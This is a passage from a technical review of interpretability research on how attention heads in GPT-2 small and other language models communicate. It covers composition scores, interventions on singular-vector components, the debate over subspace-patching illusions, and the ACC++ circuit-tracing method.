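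A search that includes such tests can still miss one head of the pair. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Anthropic's language model Claude received only the weights of three transformers and tried to work out which heads did what. In all 15 runs, it computed composition scores, compared them with random matrices, and tested later heads for the kind of match that induction requires. In the model labelled Python, it named the copying head, 3.1, in all five runs, along with three other heads from the same layer, but it never named the previous-token head, 2.0. These runs test Claude's whole analysis, not just the score, but they are closer to a real search than the earlier examples because Claude wasn't told which heads to start from.

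### Searching for unknown channels

Almost all the successes above begin with a circuit that researchers had already found by running the model. Merullo and colleagues say they rely heavily on this knowledge. They knew that head 7.9 mattered and which head it wrote to, so they had only 64 components to compare.

A search without such hints would be far larger. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. With 64 components per writing head and three types of composition, the search would produce about 1.8 million scores. Some will be high for reasons unrelated to any task. Comparing a component only with others in the same head doesn't measure how often unrelated heads produce an equally large outlier.

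High overlap also doesn't prove that a head passes on anything useful. In the projection kernel's wiring diagram, head 4.7 looks like a hub because the strongest value links often lead to it and its output overlaps with the inputs of many later heads. But it attends mostly to its own token, so it writes information back to the stream it came from, where later heads could have read the original directly. We can't tell from the weights alone whether 4.7 adds anything.

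Merullo and colleagues ran a partial search for new channels. They kept mover head 9.9 as the receiver, scored every component of every head before layer 9 against its query side, and recorded each head's best component. Four heads that nobody had linked to copying scored highly, through components 6.1.1, 6.2.5, 6.7.3 and 8.3.0. The last had the strongest composition with 9.9 of any head in the model, ahead of all the inhibition heads.

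However, they had to run the model to find out what head 8.3 does. On web text, it often attended to a word that could plausibly come next. In short texts such as "I see the pork. I am eating", where the noun either did or didn't suit the verb, it gave about 35% of its attention to suitable nouns and about 5% to unsuitable ones. It isn't a mover head, since it scored 0% on a copying test where 9.9 scored 100%. It also doesn't seem to be an inhibition head, since removing 8.3.0 changed the inhibition score on the indirect object task by less than 0.01.

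Merullo and colleagues suggest that 8.3 passes the mover head information about which earlier words are relevant. When they added a large multiple of 8.3's output direction to the stream, 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 had selected rose from 9% to 12% on average, but the effect was inconsistent across examples. They leave 8.3's function an open question. The search found a connection worth investigating, but the highest-scoring component in the model had almost no effect on the one task where the receiver's role was well understood. The size of a score is therefore a poor guide to how much a channel matters for a given behaviour.

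The weights don't show when a channel is in use. A head may write a direction only at tokens the later head never attends to, and the two heads would still have a high composition score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) objects to the score on related grounds, finding that the singular vectors relevant to a task depend on the model's input. It uses the input to trace the indirect object circuit across all of GPT-2 small's heads and layers.

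Weight-only scores also leave out the feed-forward blocks. If an earlier head's signal passes through one of these blocks before reaching a later head, the two heads may have no direct overlap.

### Rotary embeddings and larger models

A head with rotary embeddings has a separate QK matrix for each distance between tokens, because the rotation is linear once the distance is fixed. Merullo and colleagues instead attribute the lack of a single QK matrix to non-linearities between the queries and keys. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) rebuilds the attention scores of rotary models from a small set of weight matrices, one per rotation frequency, and matches the model's own scores to within about one part in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. The weights and the distance therefore determine how a rotary head scores any two streams. One could compute a composition score at every distance, though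 a component might be an outlier at some distances and not at others. A receiver that always attends one token back would need only the score for that distance, but an induction head looks back by a different amount each time, so one would have to combine scores from many distances.

A simpler way round the problem, which Merullo and colleagues suggested but didn't try, is to score the query and key matrices separately. The rotation doesn't affect which directions these matrices read. The projection kernel and a simplified composition score in the same paper both work this way. The simplified score uses only the later head's query, key or value matrix and the earlier head's output matrix. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, a rotary model, it reaches 0.379 for keys, slightly above the projection kernel and well above the ordinary score's 0.275. It also beats the ordinary score on average in BLOOM-560M,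 which has no rotary embeddings, so avoiding the rotation is probably not the only benefit. However, separate scores don't show what a query direction is matched against. An earlier head may write something that a later head's queries read strongly, but this will have little effect on attention if the keys contain nothing to match it.

Many recent models, including Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same key and value matrices. Any measure of what their keys or values read will be identical for these heads, so it can't show which of them is the receiver.

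Weight-only results exist for larger rotary models, but they describe single heads rather than pairs. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) computes a number, ρ, that reflects how strongly a head's weights are tied to the rotation. In four rotary models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with lower ρ tended to behave more like induction heads, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model all fell within the lowest 7% to 30% of values. This makes sense because an induction head has to match a token's content wherever it occurs. But many heads with low ρ aren't induction heads, which the paper attributes to induction taking more than one head. A low ρ shows that a head could match content at any distance, but not whether a previous-token head supplies the keys it would need.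 The piecewise score failed to find that connection in GPT-2 small.

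## Does the model's behaviour depend on these channels?

A high composition score shows that one head is well placed to send a signal to another, but not that the model relies on the signal. To test whether it does, researchers have to change what passes through the channel and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Merullo and colleagues did this on the indirect object task for the components they had identified in GPT-2 small's weights.

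They measured the effect in the receiving head, mover head 9.9. Their inhibition score is the attention 9.9 gives to the correct name minus the attention it gives to the first mention of the repeated name. In the sentence about John and Mary, this is the attention to "Mary" minus the attention to the first "John". The score is 1 if all the attention goes to "Mary", 0 if the two names get equal amounts, and −1 if it all goes to "John". The unmodified model averages about 0.7.

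The inhibition score is a sensitive measure because head 9.9 reads the channel directly, but it doesn't measure the model's answer. Backup heads can take over from the mover heads, so the model can still output "Mary" after losing some inhibition in 9.9. A full test of the channel must therefore also measure the output.

### Removing components

The simplest intervention deletes one component. Merullo and colleagues decomposed a head's OV matrix, set one of its 64 singular values to zero, and rebuilt the value and output matrices from the remaining components. This edits the weights, so the head loses that component on every prompt.

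Deleting the component with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7% to 14%, but it had no strong effect in head 7.3. A drop of 7% to 14% is notable for so small an edit, which removes one of 64 components from one head while the other three inhibition heads continue to send their signals. Within each head, the effect was mostly concentrated in one or two components, which tended to be the ones whose composition scores stood out.

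The opposite experiment keeps one component in each inhibition head and deletes the rest. When Merullo and colleagues kept the component that composed best with head 9.9, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept each head's strongest component instead, it fell to 0.04. So the 4 components that compose best with head 9.9, out of 256 in total, preserve a little under half of the inhibition.

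The missing 0.4 shows that the best-composing components don't carry the whole signal. The deleted components also contributed, either directly or by adding up to something the mover head could use.

### Changing what the channel carries

Deleting a component shows that it matters but not what it means. To find out, Merullo and colleagues replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of the direction that one component writes. They tried a range of positive and negative multiples on 200 sentences, half with the repeated name first and half with the correct name first. The inserted vector comes from the weights, so it contains no information about the names in the sentence or their positions.

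Changing one number, the multiple of component 8.10.1, was enough to control which name the mover head avoided. Negative multiples raised the inhibition score when the repeated name came first and lowered it when the correct name came first. Positive multiples had the reverse effect. Negative values therefore make the head avoid the first name and positive values make it avoid the second, regardless of which names they are. The model's ordinary activations also fall on either side of zero, depending on which position the head should avoid.

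Random heads didn't have this effect, and neither did component 8.3.0. The second control is more informative because 8.3.0 has the highest composition score with 9.9 of any component in the model. Scaling 8.3.0 changed the inhibition score, but the change didn't depend on the position of the names. So adding a large vector in a direction that 9.9 reads isn't enough to cause the switch between positions.

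Merullo and colleagues also intervened one step earlier, on the two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 that feed the inhibition heads. Adding or removing a name's duplicate signal changed which name the mover head avoided. This two-dimensional channel therefore affects attention six layers later, through the inhibition heads.

The evidence for Pythia-160M is similar but more limited. The model's developers released copies from throughout training, so Merullo and colleagues could add the inhibition component, 6.6.2, from the fully trained model to the same head in earlier copies. Adding it strengthened the inhibition in the mover head, and subtracting it weakened the inhibition. This shows that the mover head in the earlier copies could already respond to this direction, but not that those copies were using it, because the component came from a later stage of training.

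### A task with more than two items

The indirect object task has only two names, so one direction is enough. To see what the channel does when there are more candidates, Merullo and colleagues designed the Laundry List task. The first sentence of each prompt lists objects to buy, such as a pencil, a cup and a leash. The second sentence repeats them in a different order and stops before the last one, which the model has to supply. The objects come from a set of 22 common nouns, and there are 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

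GPT-2 small does worse as the lists get longer, and it tends to choose the last object in the list whether or not it is correct. The inhibition heads are also active in this task. They attend to the objects that have already appeared twice, and the mover head avoids those objects. On ordinary web text, the same heads are active when the model is about to continue a series, as in "serotonin, dopamine, and", so the channel isn't specific to artificial prompts.

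Scaling a single component no longer works well here. It can move the mover head's attention to the first or last object, but not to those in the middle. This is probably because each object's attention score changes roughly linearly with the multiple of the component. At large enough multiples in either direction, the object whose score rises fastest in that direction gets the most attention. An object with a middling slope can do so only near the centre, and only if its score starts high enough.

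With more components, an object can stand out in more directions. Merullo and colleagues took the best component from each of three heads, 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1, and set all three by hand. (The paper's text calls the third one 8.6.10, but the figures show head 8.10 and component 8.10.1, so this is probably a slip.) They tried every combination of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, 9,261 in total, and recorded which object the mover head attended to most for each one.

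In the resulting three-dimensional space, the first and last objects each have a large region, and the objects between them have wedges that get thinner as the list grows. The space works as an index, in which a point selects an object by its place in the list. At around 9 or 10 objects, the wedges become so small that they start to break up.

Merullo and colleagues then tested whether the index affects the model's answers. For each prompt, they set the three components to a point in the region for the correct object. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

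The intervention requires knowing the answer, so the gains don't mean that GPT-2 small got better at working out which object is missing. The experiment is useful because it separates two possible causes of failure. Setting the index by hand should fix errors that occur because earlier heads send the wrong index, but not errors that occur because later heads can't use it. The rise from 64% to 86% suggests that some errors came from earlier heads sending the wrong index. The errors that remain at eight objects, nearly half of all answers, suggest that later heads can't always use the right one. Merullo and colleagues attribute these remaining errors to a lack of room in the channel, which fits the shrinking wedges, but the experiment can't rule out other limits. A region shows where the mover head attends on average, so the same point may select the wrong object on some prompts, and the model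 may also fail to output the object that the mover head selects.

The capacity limit may be specific to GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues also tested models with up to 6.9 billion parameters from two older families, OPT and Pythia. Accuracy fell with list length in these models too, but more slowly, and Pythia-6.9B did well on lists of up to about 10 objects. They didn't look for the channel in the larger models and don't claim that it explains those models' errors.

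### How a patch can create its own pathway

In several of these experiments, inserting a signal into a small subspace changes the model's behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this can happen even when the model doesn't normally use the subspace for that signal.

Their concern is with subspace patching. A researcher runs the model on two prompts and replaces the part of an activation that lies in some subspace in one run with the same part from the other. If the answer changes as expected, the subspace seems to contain the information that differs between the prompts.

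Their example is a small network that takes a number x and stores three numbers, (x, 0, x). Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so the output is always x. The third number carries the signal. The first varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

Suppose the input is 1, so the network stores (1, 0, 1), and we patch in values from a run where the input was 5 and the network stored (5, 0, 5). If we replace the first two numbers, we get (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1, as it should, since those two numbers play no part in the calculation. Now suppose we patch only along the diagonal between them, the direction (1, 1, 0). The runs differ by 4 in the first number, and the patch spreads this difference over both numbers, adding 2 to each. This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 =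 5. The patch has turned on a pathway that is never active otherwise, but the new output makes it look as if the network stores x along this diagonal.

The diagonal combines a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect, with a dormant direction, which could have an effect but doesn't vary. Patching either one alone would have no effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that such pairs should be common in feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers computes 3,072 numbers and then maps them to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

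To look for the problem in a real task, they applied distributed alignment search to the indirect object task. This method uses gradient descent to find the direction that most reliably changes the model's answers when patched. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They searched the feed-forward block in layer 8, which lies between the inhibition heads and the mover heads but contributes little to the task, and separately searched the residual stream after layer 8.

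The table reports two measures. The first is the average share of the logit difference that the patch removes. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100% the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The second is the share of prompts on which the model's answer switches to the wrong name.

| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
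| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0% |
| The best direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The best direction in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The feed-forward direction behaves like the diagonal in the example. Patching it removes nearly half of the logit difference, but patching the entire layer that contains it removes none. Most of the effect also disappears when the disconnected part of the direction is removed. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction isn't good evidence about what the trained weights do.

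The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. It is also similar (cosine 0.78) to the direction to which the mover heads' attention is most sensitive, and the inhibition heads write to it. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the stream is less prone to the problem because everything that earlier layers compute at a token has to pass through it. The true signal can, however, bypass a feed-forward layer, leaving dormant directions for a patch to activate.

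One complication is that no direction in the stream is disconnected from everything that comes later. Makelov and colleagues therefore counted a direction as disconnected if the queries of the three mover heads don't read it. This makes sense for a task in which those heads do most of the work, but it would miss a pathway through other heads. (How strongly the later layers read each direction of the stream is a question in its own right, which a later section takes up.)

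### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, object to calling this an illusion. They argue that real representations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that a network uses will often include a disconnected part. Removing that part could make a genuine direction look false.

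Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the three-number network. The direction (0, 0, 1) carries the signal, but the output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so most of (0, 0, 1) counts as disconnected. They calculate that with this part removed, a patch from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would class the true direction as an illusion.

However, this calculation depends on the vector's length. Removing part of a direction shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues patch along it without restoring its length to 1, although the definition of patching requires this. With the length restored, the output is 5 and the true direction passes. A footnote in the reply states that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but working through the patch directly gives the opposite result. The test still fails in the small network, because the false diagonal also passes.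 The output depends on only one direction, so every direction becomes that one once its disconnected part is removed. Comparison with patching the whole component avoids this problem. It correctly rejects the diagonal here and is also the clearest evidence against the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 small.

Wu and colleagues also criticize the first measure in the table. If a model gives one name a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers this to 50.25%, the patch has removed about half of the logit difference but barely changed the prediction. They prefer to count flipped answers, and by this measure the search that produced the feed-forward direction failed, with only 4.2% flipped. In these experiments, though, the model starts with odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. Removing 46.7% of the logit difference reduces them to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a large change even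 though it rarely flips an answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that three components with effects of this size would together be enough to change the prediction.

The choice of measure also affects how we should read Wu and colleagues' own experiments on GPT-2 small. They searched different parts of the model for the direction that encodes name position and measured the share of answers that flipped. The share was 70% for the residual stream after layer 8 and 48% for the combined output of that layer's attention heads. It was 0% for each head in the layer alone and below 20% for heads 8.6 and 8.10 together. Wu and colleagues infer that the information is spread over many heads.

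This is compatible with the finding that one component of 8.10 controls which name the model avoids. A head that supplies a fifth or a third of the signal may flip no answers by itself, but scaling a component can make its signal much larger than usual, and the inhibition score registers partial changes. Together, the experiments suggest that several heads write the same kind of positional signal and that the mover heads respond to the sum. The channel therefore spans several heads, though each head's share may be low-rank.

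### Are the inhibition components an illusion?

Merullo and colleagues addressed the objection by running this kind of patching test on their own components. The patch removed 97.5% of the logit difference but flipped only 35% of the answers, compared with −8% and 0% for the baseline.

That baseline is easy to beat, because it comes from patching the whole feed-forward layer, which should contain hardly any relevant information. The illusory direction in that layer is a more demanding comparison, and the inhibition components do much better than its 46.7% and 4.2%. They do somewhat worse than the whole residual stream, which scores 123.6% and 54.8%, as we would expect if they carry most of the positional signal but not all of it.

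The low share of flipped answers reflects the size of the patch's average effect. When a patch roughly cancels the model's preference on average, many individual answers stay the same. Makelov and colleagues also patched the direction to which the mover heads' attention is most sensitive, which removed 111.5% of the logit difference and flipped 45.1% of the answers. Patching that direction without its disconnected part removed 106.5% and flipped 40.6%. A patch that removes 97.5% and flips 35% fits this trend.

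Still, a large effect doesn't rule out an illusion, since a dormant pathway could be powerful. Deletion could also mislead, although it seems like better evidence because it adds nothing to the model. Makelov and colleagues note that the same phenomenon can be described as two subspaces whose effects normally cancel. If a head had two such components, deleting either one would leave the other's effect uncancelled and change the behaviour, even though the head as a whole had sent no signal.

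This is unlikely for two reasons. First, when Wang and colleagues reversed the position signal in the full output of the inhibition heads, the model came to favour the wrong name, while intervening on the whole feed-forward layer had no comparable effect. The inhibition heads therefore do send a positional signal, and the remaining question is which of their directions carry it. Second, Merullo and colleagues used SVD to take each head's components from its weights, without reference to the answers, whereas distributed alignment search can combine directions freely until the answers change.

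So the evidence rules out the simplest form of the objection, in which the inhibition heads contribute nothing and the patch alone produces the effect, but it doesn't show that the singular vectors are exactly the directions the model uses. If the true direction lay at an angle to component 8.10.1, scaling the component would still switch the names, and deleting it would still weaken the signal. The 0.3 that remains when each head keeps only one component is fully compatible with this possibility.

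Makelov and colleagues found a related problem with editing weights. ROME, a popular technique for changing a fact in a language model, adds a rank-one piece to a feed-forward layer's output matrix. In GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, they showed that such an edit is approximately equivalent to intervening on a single direction, and that this intervention stops working without its disconnected part. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that never stored the fact. Wu and colleagues criticize a companion experiment on facts because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, which makes a working direction easy to find but unlikely to generalize. Their criticism limits what the experiment shows about how models store facts, but the warning about edits still applies to the Pythia experiment, which also added a new rank-one piece, in this case to an attention head.

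### Tests in larger models

In the closest recent follow-up, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the signals that make a head attend to a particular token. They use the singular vectors of the QK matrix instead of those of the OV matrix. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) refine the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* and apply it to GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

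Each of their signals is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction of the receiving head. On the indirect object task and two others, most of the connections they found used only a single direction. They removed groups of these signals on the indirect object task and report that this often measurably affected performance. The removal barely changed the residual stream, whose cosine with the original was close to 0.99 and whose length stayed almost the same, so it is less likely that the model failed because the intervention had damaged the stream. The effect did not appear in every case, which means that some signals that determined where a head attended had little influence on the answer.

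For much larger models, the evidence concerns the residual stream as a whole rather than channels between particular heads. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) intervenes on subspaces of different sizes in Llama-3.1 70B, layer by layer, on tasks such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. These subspaces describe what the stream contains at a given layer.

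*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes something closer to the index in the list task. It proposes that a model tracking the characters, objects and object states in a story gives each one an ordering ID, which marks its place in the sequence. To locate these IDs, the researchers swapped the residual streams of the relevant tokens between two stories. Swapping the streams of the character and object tokens had the predicted effect across layers 20 to 34, and the information at the state tokens was clearest between layers 33 and 38. These layers are far deeper than any in GPT-2 small. This makes it more plausible that larger models also refer to items by position. But the swaps replace the whole stream at a token, so they don't test whether a few directions would have been enough, or which heads write and read them.

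## What does a head read when it attends to a particular token?

Most of the experiments on the inhibition heads changed what a head writes, so they don't show which directions the receiving head reads when it attends to one token instead of another. In GPT-2 small, a head's QK matrix reads 64 directions with fairly even strength, but a particular attention weight may depend on only a few of them. Merullo and colleagues looked for connections in the weights alone and picked one or two components of a head by hand. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella run the model on a prompt and use the resulting vectors to pick the directions automatically.

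### Splitting one attention score

The method starts with the SVD of a head's QK matrix. Component *k* has a strength σₖ, a query-side direction uₖ and a key-side direction vₖ. If token *i* attends to token *j*, the attention score before scaling and softmax is

score = Σₖ σₖ (uₖ · xᵢ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

In GPT-2 small this sum has 64 terms. Each term multiplies how far the attending token's stream extends along uₖ by how far the attended token's stream extends along vₖ, so a term near zero on either side contributes almost nothing. (GPT-2 also adds constants, called biases, to its queries and keys. Franco and Crovella include them by giving each stream an extra coordinate that always equals 1.)

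Some terms are positive and some are negative, and many cancel. Franco and Crovella define the noise as the largest set of terms whose sum is at most zero, and the signal as the rest. Suppose a head's only terms were 5, 2, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.6. The last three add up to −0.5, and including the 2 would raise the sum to 1.5, so those three are the noise. The signal is 5 and 2, which add up to 7, slightly more than the full score of 6.5. The rule keeps the fewest terms that can add up to at least the full score.

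They applied this rule to GPT-2 small on 256 prompts from the indirect object task, built from 15 templates and 106 names. They considered only cases in which a head puts more than half of its attention on one token, which they call firing. They excluded attention to the first token, where heads usually attend when they have nothing useful to move. The rule typically kept 20 or fewer of the 64 terms, and often only 2 or 3. They call this sparse attention decomposition. The counts were also small on 256 unrelated snippets from the Pile, a large collection of text, so the result isn't specific to the indirect object task.

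A small count is weaker evidence than it seems, because cancellation between positive and negative terms can produce one on its own. If the 64 terms were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the rule would typically keep about three of them when their total was positive, and about nine when it was two standard deviations above zero. Firing heads have unusually high scores, so nine is probably the fairer comparison, but the count still depends on how large the score is relative to its terms.

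The directions that survive are better evidence. Head 8.6, an inhibition head, used about the same six directions whenever it fired. Mover head 9.9 used a larger set, with 12 directions appearing in at least 100 firings. The length of a token's residual stream projected onto the 12 key-side directions cleanly separated names from other words, so this head reads, among other things, whether a token is a name. Random cancellation wouldn't produce a set with such a clear meaning, although some repetition is expected because all the prompts come from 15 templates.

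The other two plotted heads were at opposite extremes. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad set of directions, which makes sense for a head that has to check whether two tokens are identical. Previous-token head 4.11 relied mainly on a single direction. These counts describe only what makes a head attend, and what it then writes can have a very different dimension. Head 3.0 reads many directions to recognize a duplicate, but two of its OV components were enough to mark one. Head 4.11 may write many directions despite reading mainly one, since it has to convey which of many tokens came before.

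Head 4.11 probably uses more than one direction to find the previous token, although Franco and Crovella suggest that detecting adjacent tokens requires only a one-dimensional feature. A single component ranks the attended tokens in the same order for every query, or in exactly the reverse order, so it is poorly suited to singling out the previous token at each position. Part of this direction's large contribution to the score may also be the same for every token, in which case the softmax cancels that part. The 2024 method can't detect this because it splits one token's score without comparing it with the others.

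### Tracing a signal to the heads that wrote it

After selecting a few directions, Franco and Crovella look for the earlier heads that wrote along them. They project each earlier head's output at the attending token onto the selected query-side directions, and its output at the attended token onto the key-side directions. They weight each projection by the square root of the component's strength, adjust for layer normalization, and add up the results to estimate how much that head contributed.

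Singular-vector tracing keeps the smallest set of earlier heads that accounts for at least 70% of the total contribution. If one of these heads is also firing at the relevant token, the method repeats the procedure there and continues towards the start of the model. It needs only one run of the model per prompt, whereas path patching needs many runs and a set of contrasting sentences.

Selecting directions makes it much easier to identify which earlier heads a head reads from. When Franco and Crovella used all 64 directions to trace the inputs to mover heads 9.9 and 10.0 at the final "to", many heads had high scores and the known senders didn't stand out. With only the selected directions, inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both mover heads, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for 9.9. A sparse decomposition helps because nearly every earlier head writes something into a later head's 64-dimensional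 reading subspace, but far fewer write much along the few directions that account for the score.

The full trace started at the three mover heads and covered all 256 prompts. Keeping only connections that appeared more than 170 times left 21 heads. These included 11 of the 16 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit that such a trace could reach, for a precision of 52% and a recall of 69%. Some of the extra heads may be errors, but others may belong to the circuit. Head 2.8, for example, attends to verbs that take two objects, such as "gave", and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6. The trace also showed that much of what the mover heads read at the correct name comes from very early layers, a part of the circuit that earlier work hadn't traced.

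A query-side signal affects the score only when the attended token's stream also has a component along the paired key-side direction, but the contribution formula omits this second factor. The formula can therefore overstate a head's contribution when the head writes along a direction that has little effect on the score for this particular pair of tokens. The 2025 version of the method uses the full product.

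### Does removing a traced signal change the answer?

Franco and Crovella tested individual connections by projecting the earlier head's output onto the selected directions, then subtracting that projection or adding a second copy of it. A global intervention changes the earlier head's output, so it can affect every later component, while a local intervention changes only the receiving head's input.

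For nearly all the connections tested, removing the signal lowered the logit difference and adding a second copy raised it, as predicted. Stronger connections in the trace generally had larger effects. These interventions changed the stream very little. Its cosine with the original was usually above 0.999, and its length usually changed by less than 1%. Testing both removal and addition is more informative than testing removal alone, because general damage to the model could lower its performance but is unlikely to improve it.

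As a control, they intervened along the same number of directions, chosen at random from those the rule had rejected for that receiver. The vector added or removed may still differ in length. If the directions the rule selected contain more of the earlier head's output, part of their larger effect could come from a larger intervention.

Some connections didn't behave as expected. Locally removing signals to mover head 9.6 lowered its attention scores, as predicted, but improved the model's performance. Other heads can compensate for a lost signal, which would easily explain a small effect, but an improvement is harder to explain this way. The drop in attention was nearly guaranteed, since the method chose these directions for their large positive terms in the attention score. The effect on the answer is a better test, and it depends on everything later in the model.

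Globally removing the traced signals from both heads 0.9 and 0.11, which feed parallel routes, had a larger effect than removing them from either head alone. Removing signals from connections in series often had no such additive effect, as we would expect if cutting a route once already stops most of its signal.

### Comparing a token with its competitors

A high score doesn't guarantee attention, because the softmax depends on how a token's score compares with the others. In their 2025 paper, Franco and Crovella therefore split a different quantity, called relative attention:

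relative attention = a token's score − the average score of the other available tokens

If the scores are 6, 3, 2 and 1, the first token's relative attention is its score minus the mean of the other three, or 6 − 2 = 4. Adding 10 to every score changes neither this value nor the softmax output. Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it is an exact sum of contributions from the singular directions, and each of those is a sum of contributions from the earlier components that wrote along that direction.

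In *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace. They approximate this by taking the fewest singular directions whose terms together reach the total relative attention, then the fewest earlier components whose contributions along those directions together reach it.

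If removing a set of signals brings a token's relative attention down to zero or below, the token can get at most a uniform share of the head's attention. To see why, suppose a head can attend to *d* tokens and gives one of them more than 1/*d* of its attention. The exponential of that token's score must then exceed the average exponential of the others' scores. That average is at least as large as the exponential of their average score, because the exponential curve bends upwards. So the token's score exceeds the others' average, and its relative attention is positive. This guarantee applies to one head's attention with everything else held fixed, and it doesn't extend to the model's answer.

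Franco and Crovella tested the method on models including GPT-2 and Gemma-2 2B. It consistently found small subspaces, and the resulting circuits matched published ones about as well as circuits from existing methods did. Removing the signals affected task performance while barely changing the residual stream. Like the 2024 method, the trace needs only one run per prompt.

The converse of the proven result is false. Suppose three tokens have scores of 3, 4 and −10. The first has a relative attention of 6 but gets only 27% of the attention, less than a third. If an earlier component lowers the third token's score from −10 to −20, the first token's relative attention rises to 11, but its share of attention barely changes. The method would attribute a large contribution to that component for suppressing a token that already received almost no attention.

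In their follow-up on prompt-specific circuits, Franco and colleagues confirm that the linear measure had added spurious components to the traces. Their new method, ACC++, works with the softmax directly. It treats each pairing of an earlier component with a singular direction as a separate candidate, giving roughly 7,500 candidates per side for a layer-9 head in GPT-2 small. It estimates each candidate's effect on the attention weight and removes candidates one at a time, largest effect first, recomputing the weight after each removal until it falls below a threshold.

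This makes the circuits much smaller. The table gives their average size per prompt for the indirect object task and two others, predicting a gendered pronoun and continuing with a number greater than an earlier one.

| Task | Model | Nodes, 2025 method | Nodes, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
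| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Indirect object | Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 114 | 27 | 263 | 28 |
| Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 63 | 33 | 132 | 52 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 121 | 8 | 806 | 7 |
| Greater than | GPT-2 small | 176 | 45 | 594 | 81 |
| Greater than | Pythia-160M | 78 | 43 | 177 | 88 |

GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 feed-forward blocks, so some of the 205 nodes must represent the same head or block at different tokens. The reduction is largest in Gemma-2 2B, where the older method found over 7,000 connections for a single sentence, too many for anyone to inspect.

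A smaller circuit may be incomplete, because ACC++ finds a small set of signals whose removal would stop a head from attending, and the head may also need others. Suppose a head's attention stays above the threshold only when two signals are both present. Removing the stronger one brings the attention below the threshold, so ACC++ stops there and lists only that signal. The method also stops tracing at feed-forward blocks, so it doesn't show what caused a block to write a signal.

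For models with rotary embeddings, such as Pythia and Gemma, ACC++ applies the rotation to the token vectors instead of the weights, which gives each head a single QK matrix at every distance. But this rotation depends on position, so one singular direction of the matrix can correspond to different directions in the original residual stream at different positions. In GPT-2 small, it corresponds to the same direction at every position.

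### The same head can read different signals

Because ACC++ traces each prompt separately, it can show whether a head always attends for the same reason. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for the indirect object task fell into two clusters, depending on whether the correct name or the repeated name came first. Many heads received similar signals in both clusters, but the query-side signals to mover head 9.9 had negative cosine similarity between the clusters. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that the sign of one inhibition component determines which name 9.9 avoids. The two studies used different matrices, OV and QK, so their agreement is more informative than a repeat of the same analysis.

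The signals on the key side help explain the match. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that an automated description labels as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes the corresponding signal at "to". Head 9.9 reads the signal at "to" as a query and the signal at "Kelly" as a key, and attends to "Kelly". When the correct name comes first, the descriptions are vaguer and mention general features of sentence structure.

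Franco and colleagues produced these descriptions by giving a language model the texts in which each signal was strongest. In a second test, with a language model as judge, they classed 63% of signals as interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. A signal counted as interpretable if its description fitted the strongest texts significantly more often than random ones. This criterion is lenient, because even an imprecise description can meet it. The falling percentages suggest that the approach is less reliable in the larger model.

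Pythia-160M's circuits clustered mainly by the wording of the template, not by the order of the names. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese versions of the task clustered first by template and then by language. The same heads appeared in the circuits for several languages but often read different directions. More closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and a measure of how distantly the languages are related was 0.88, though it rests on only six pairs of languages. A channel between two heads may therefore be a set of directions, with different directions used on different prompts.

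### Signals shared by many heads

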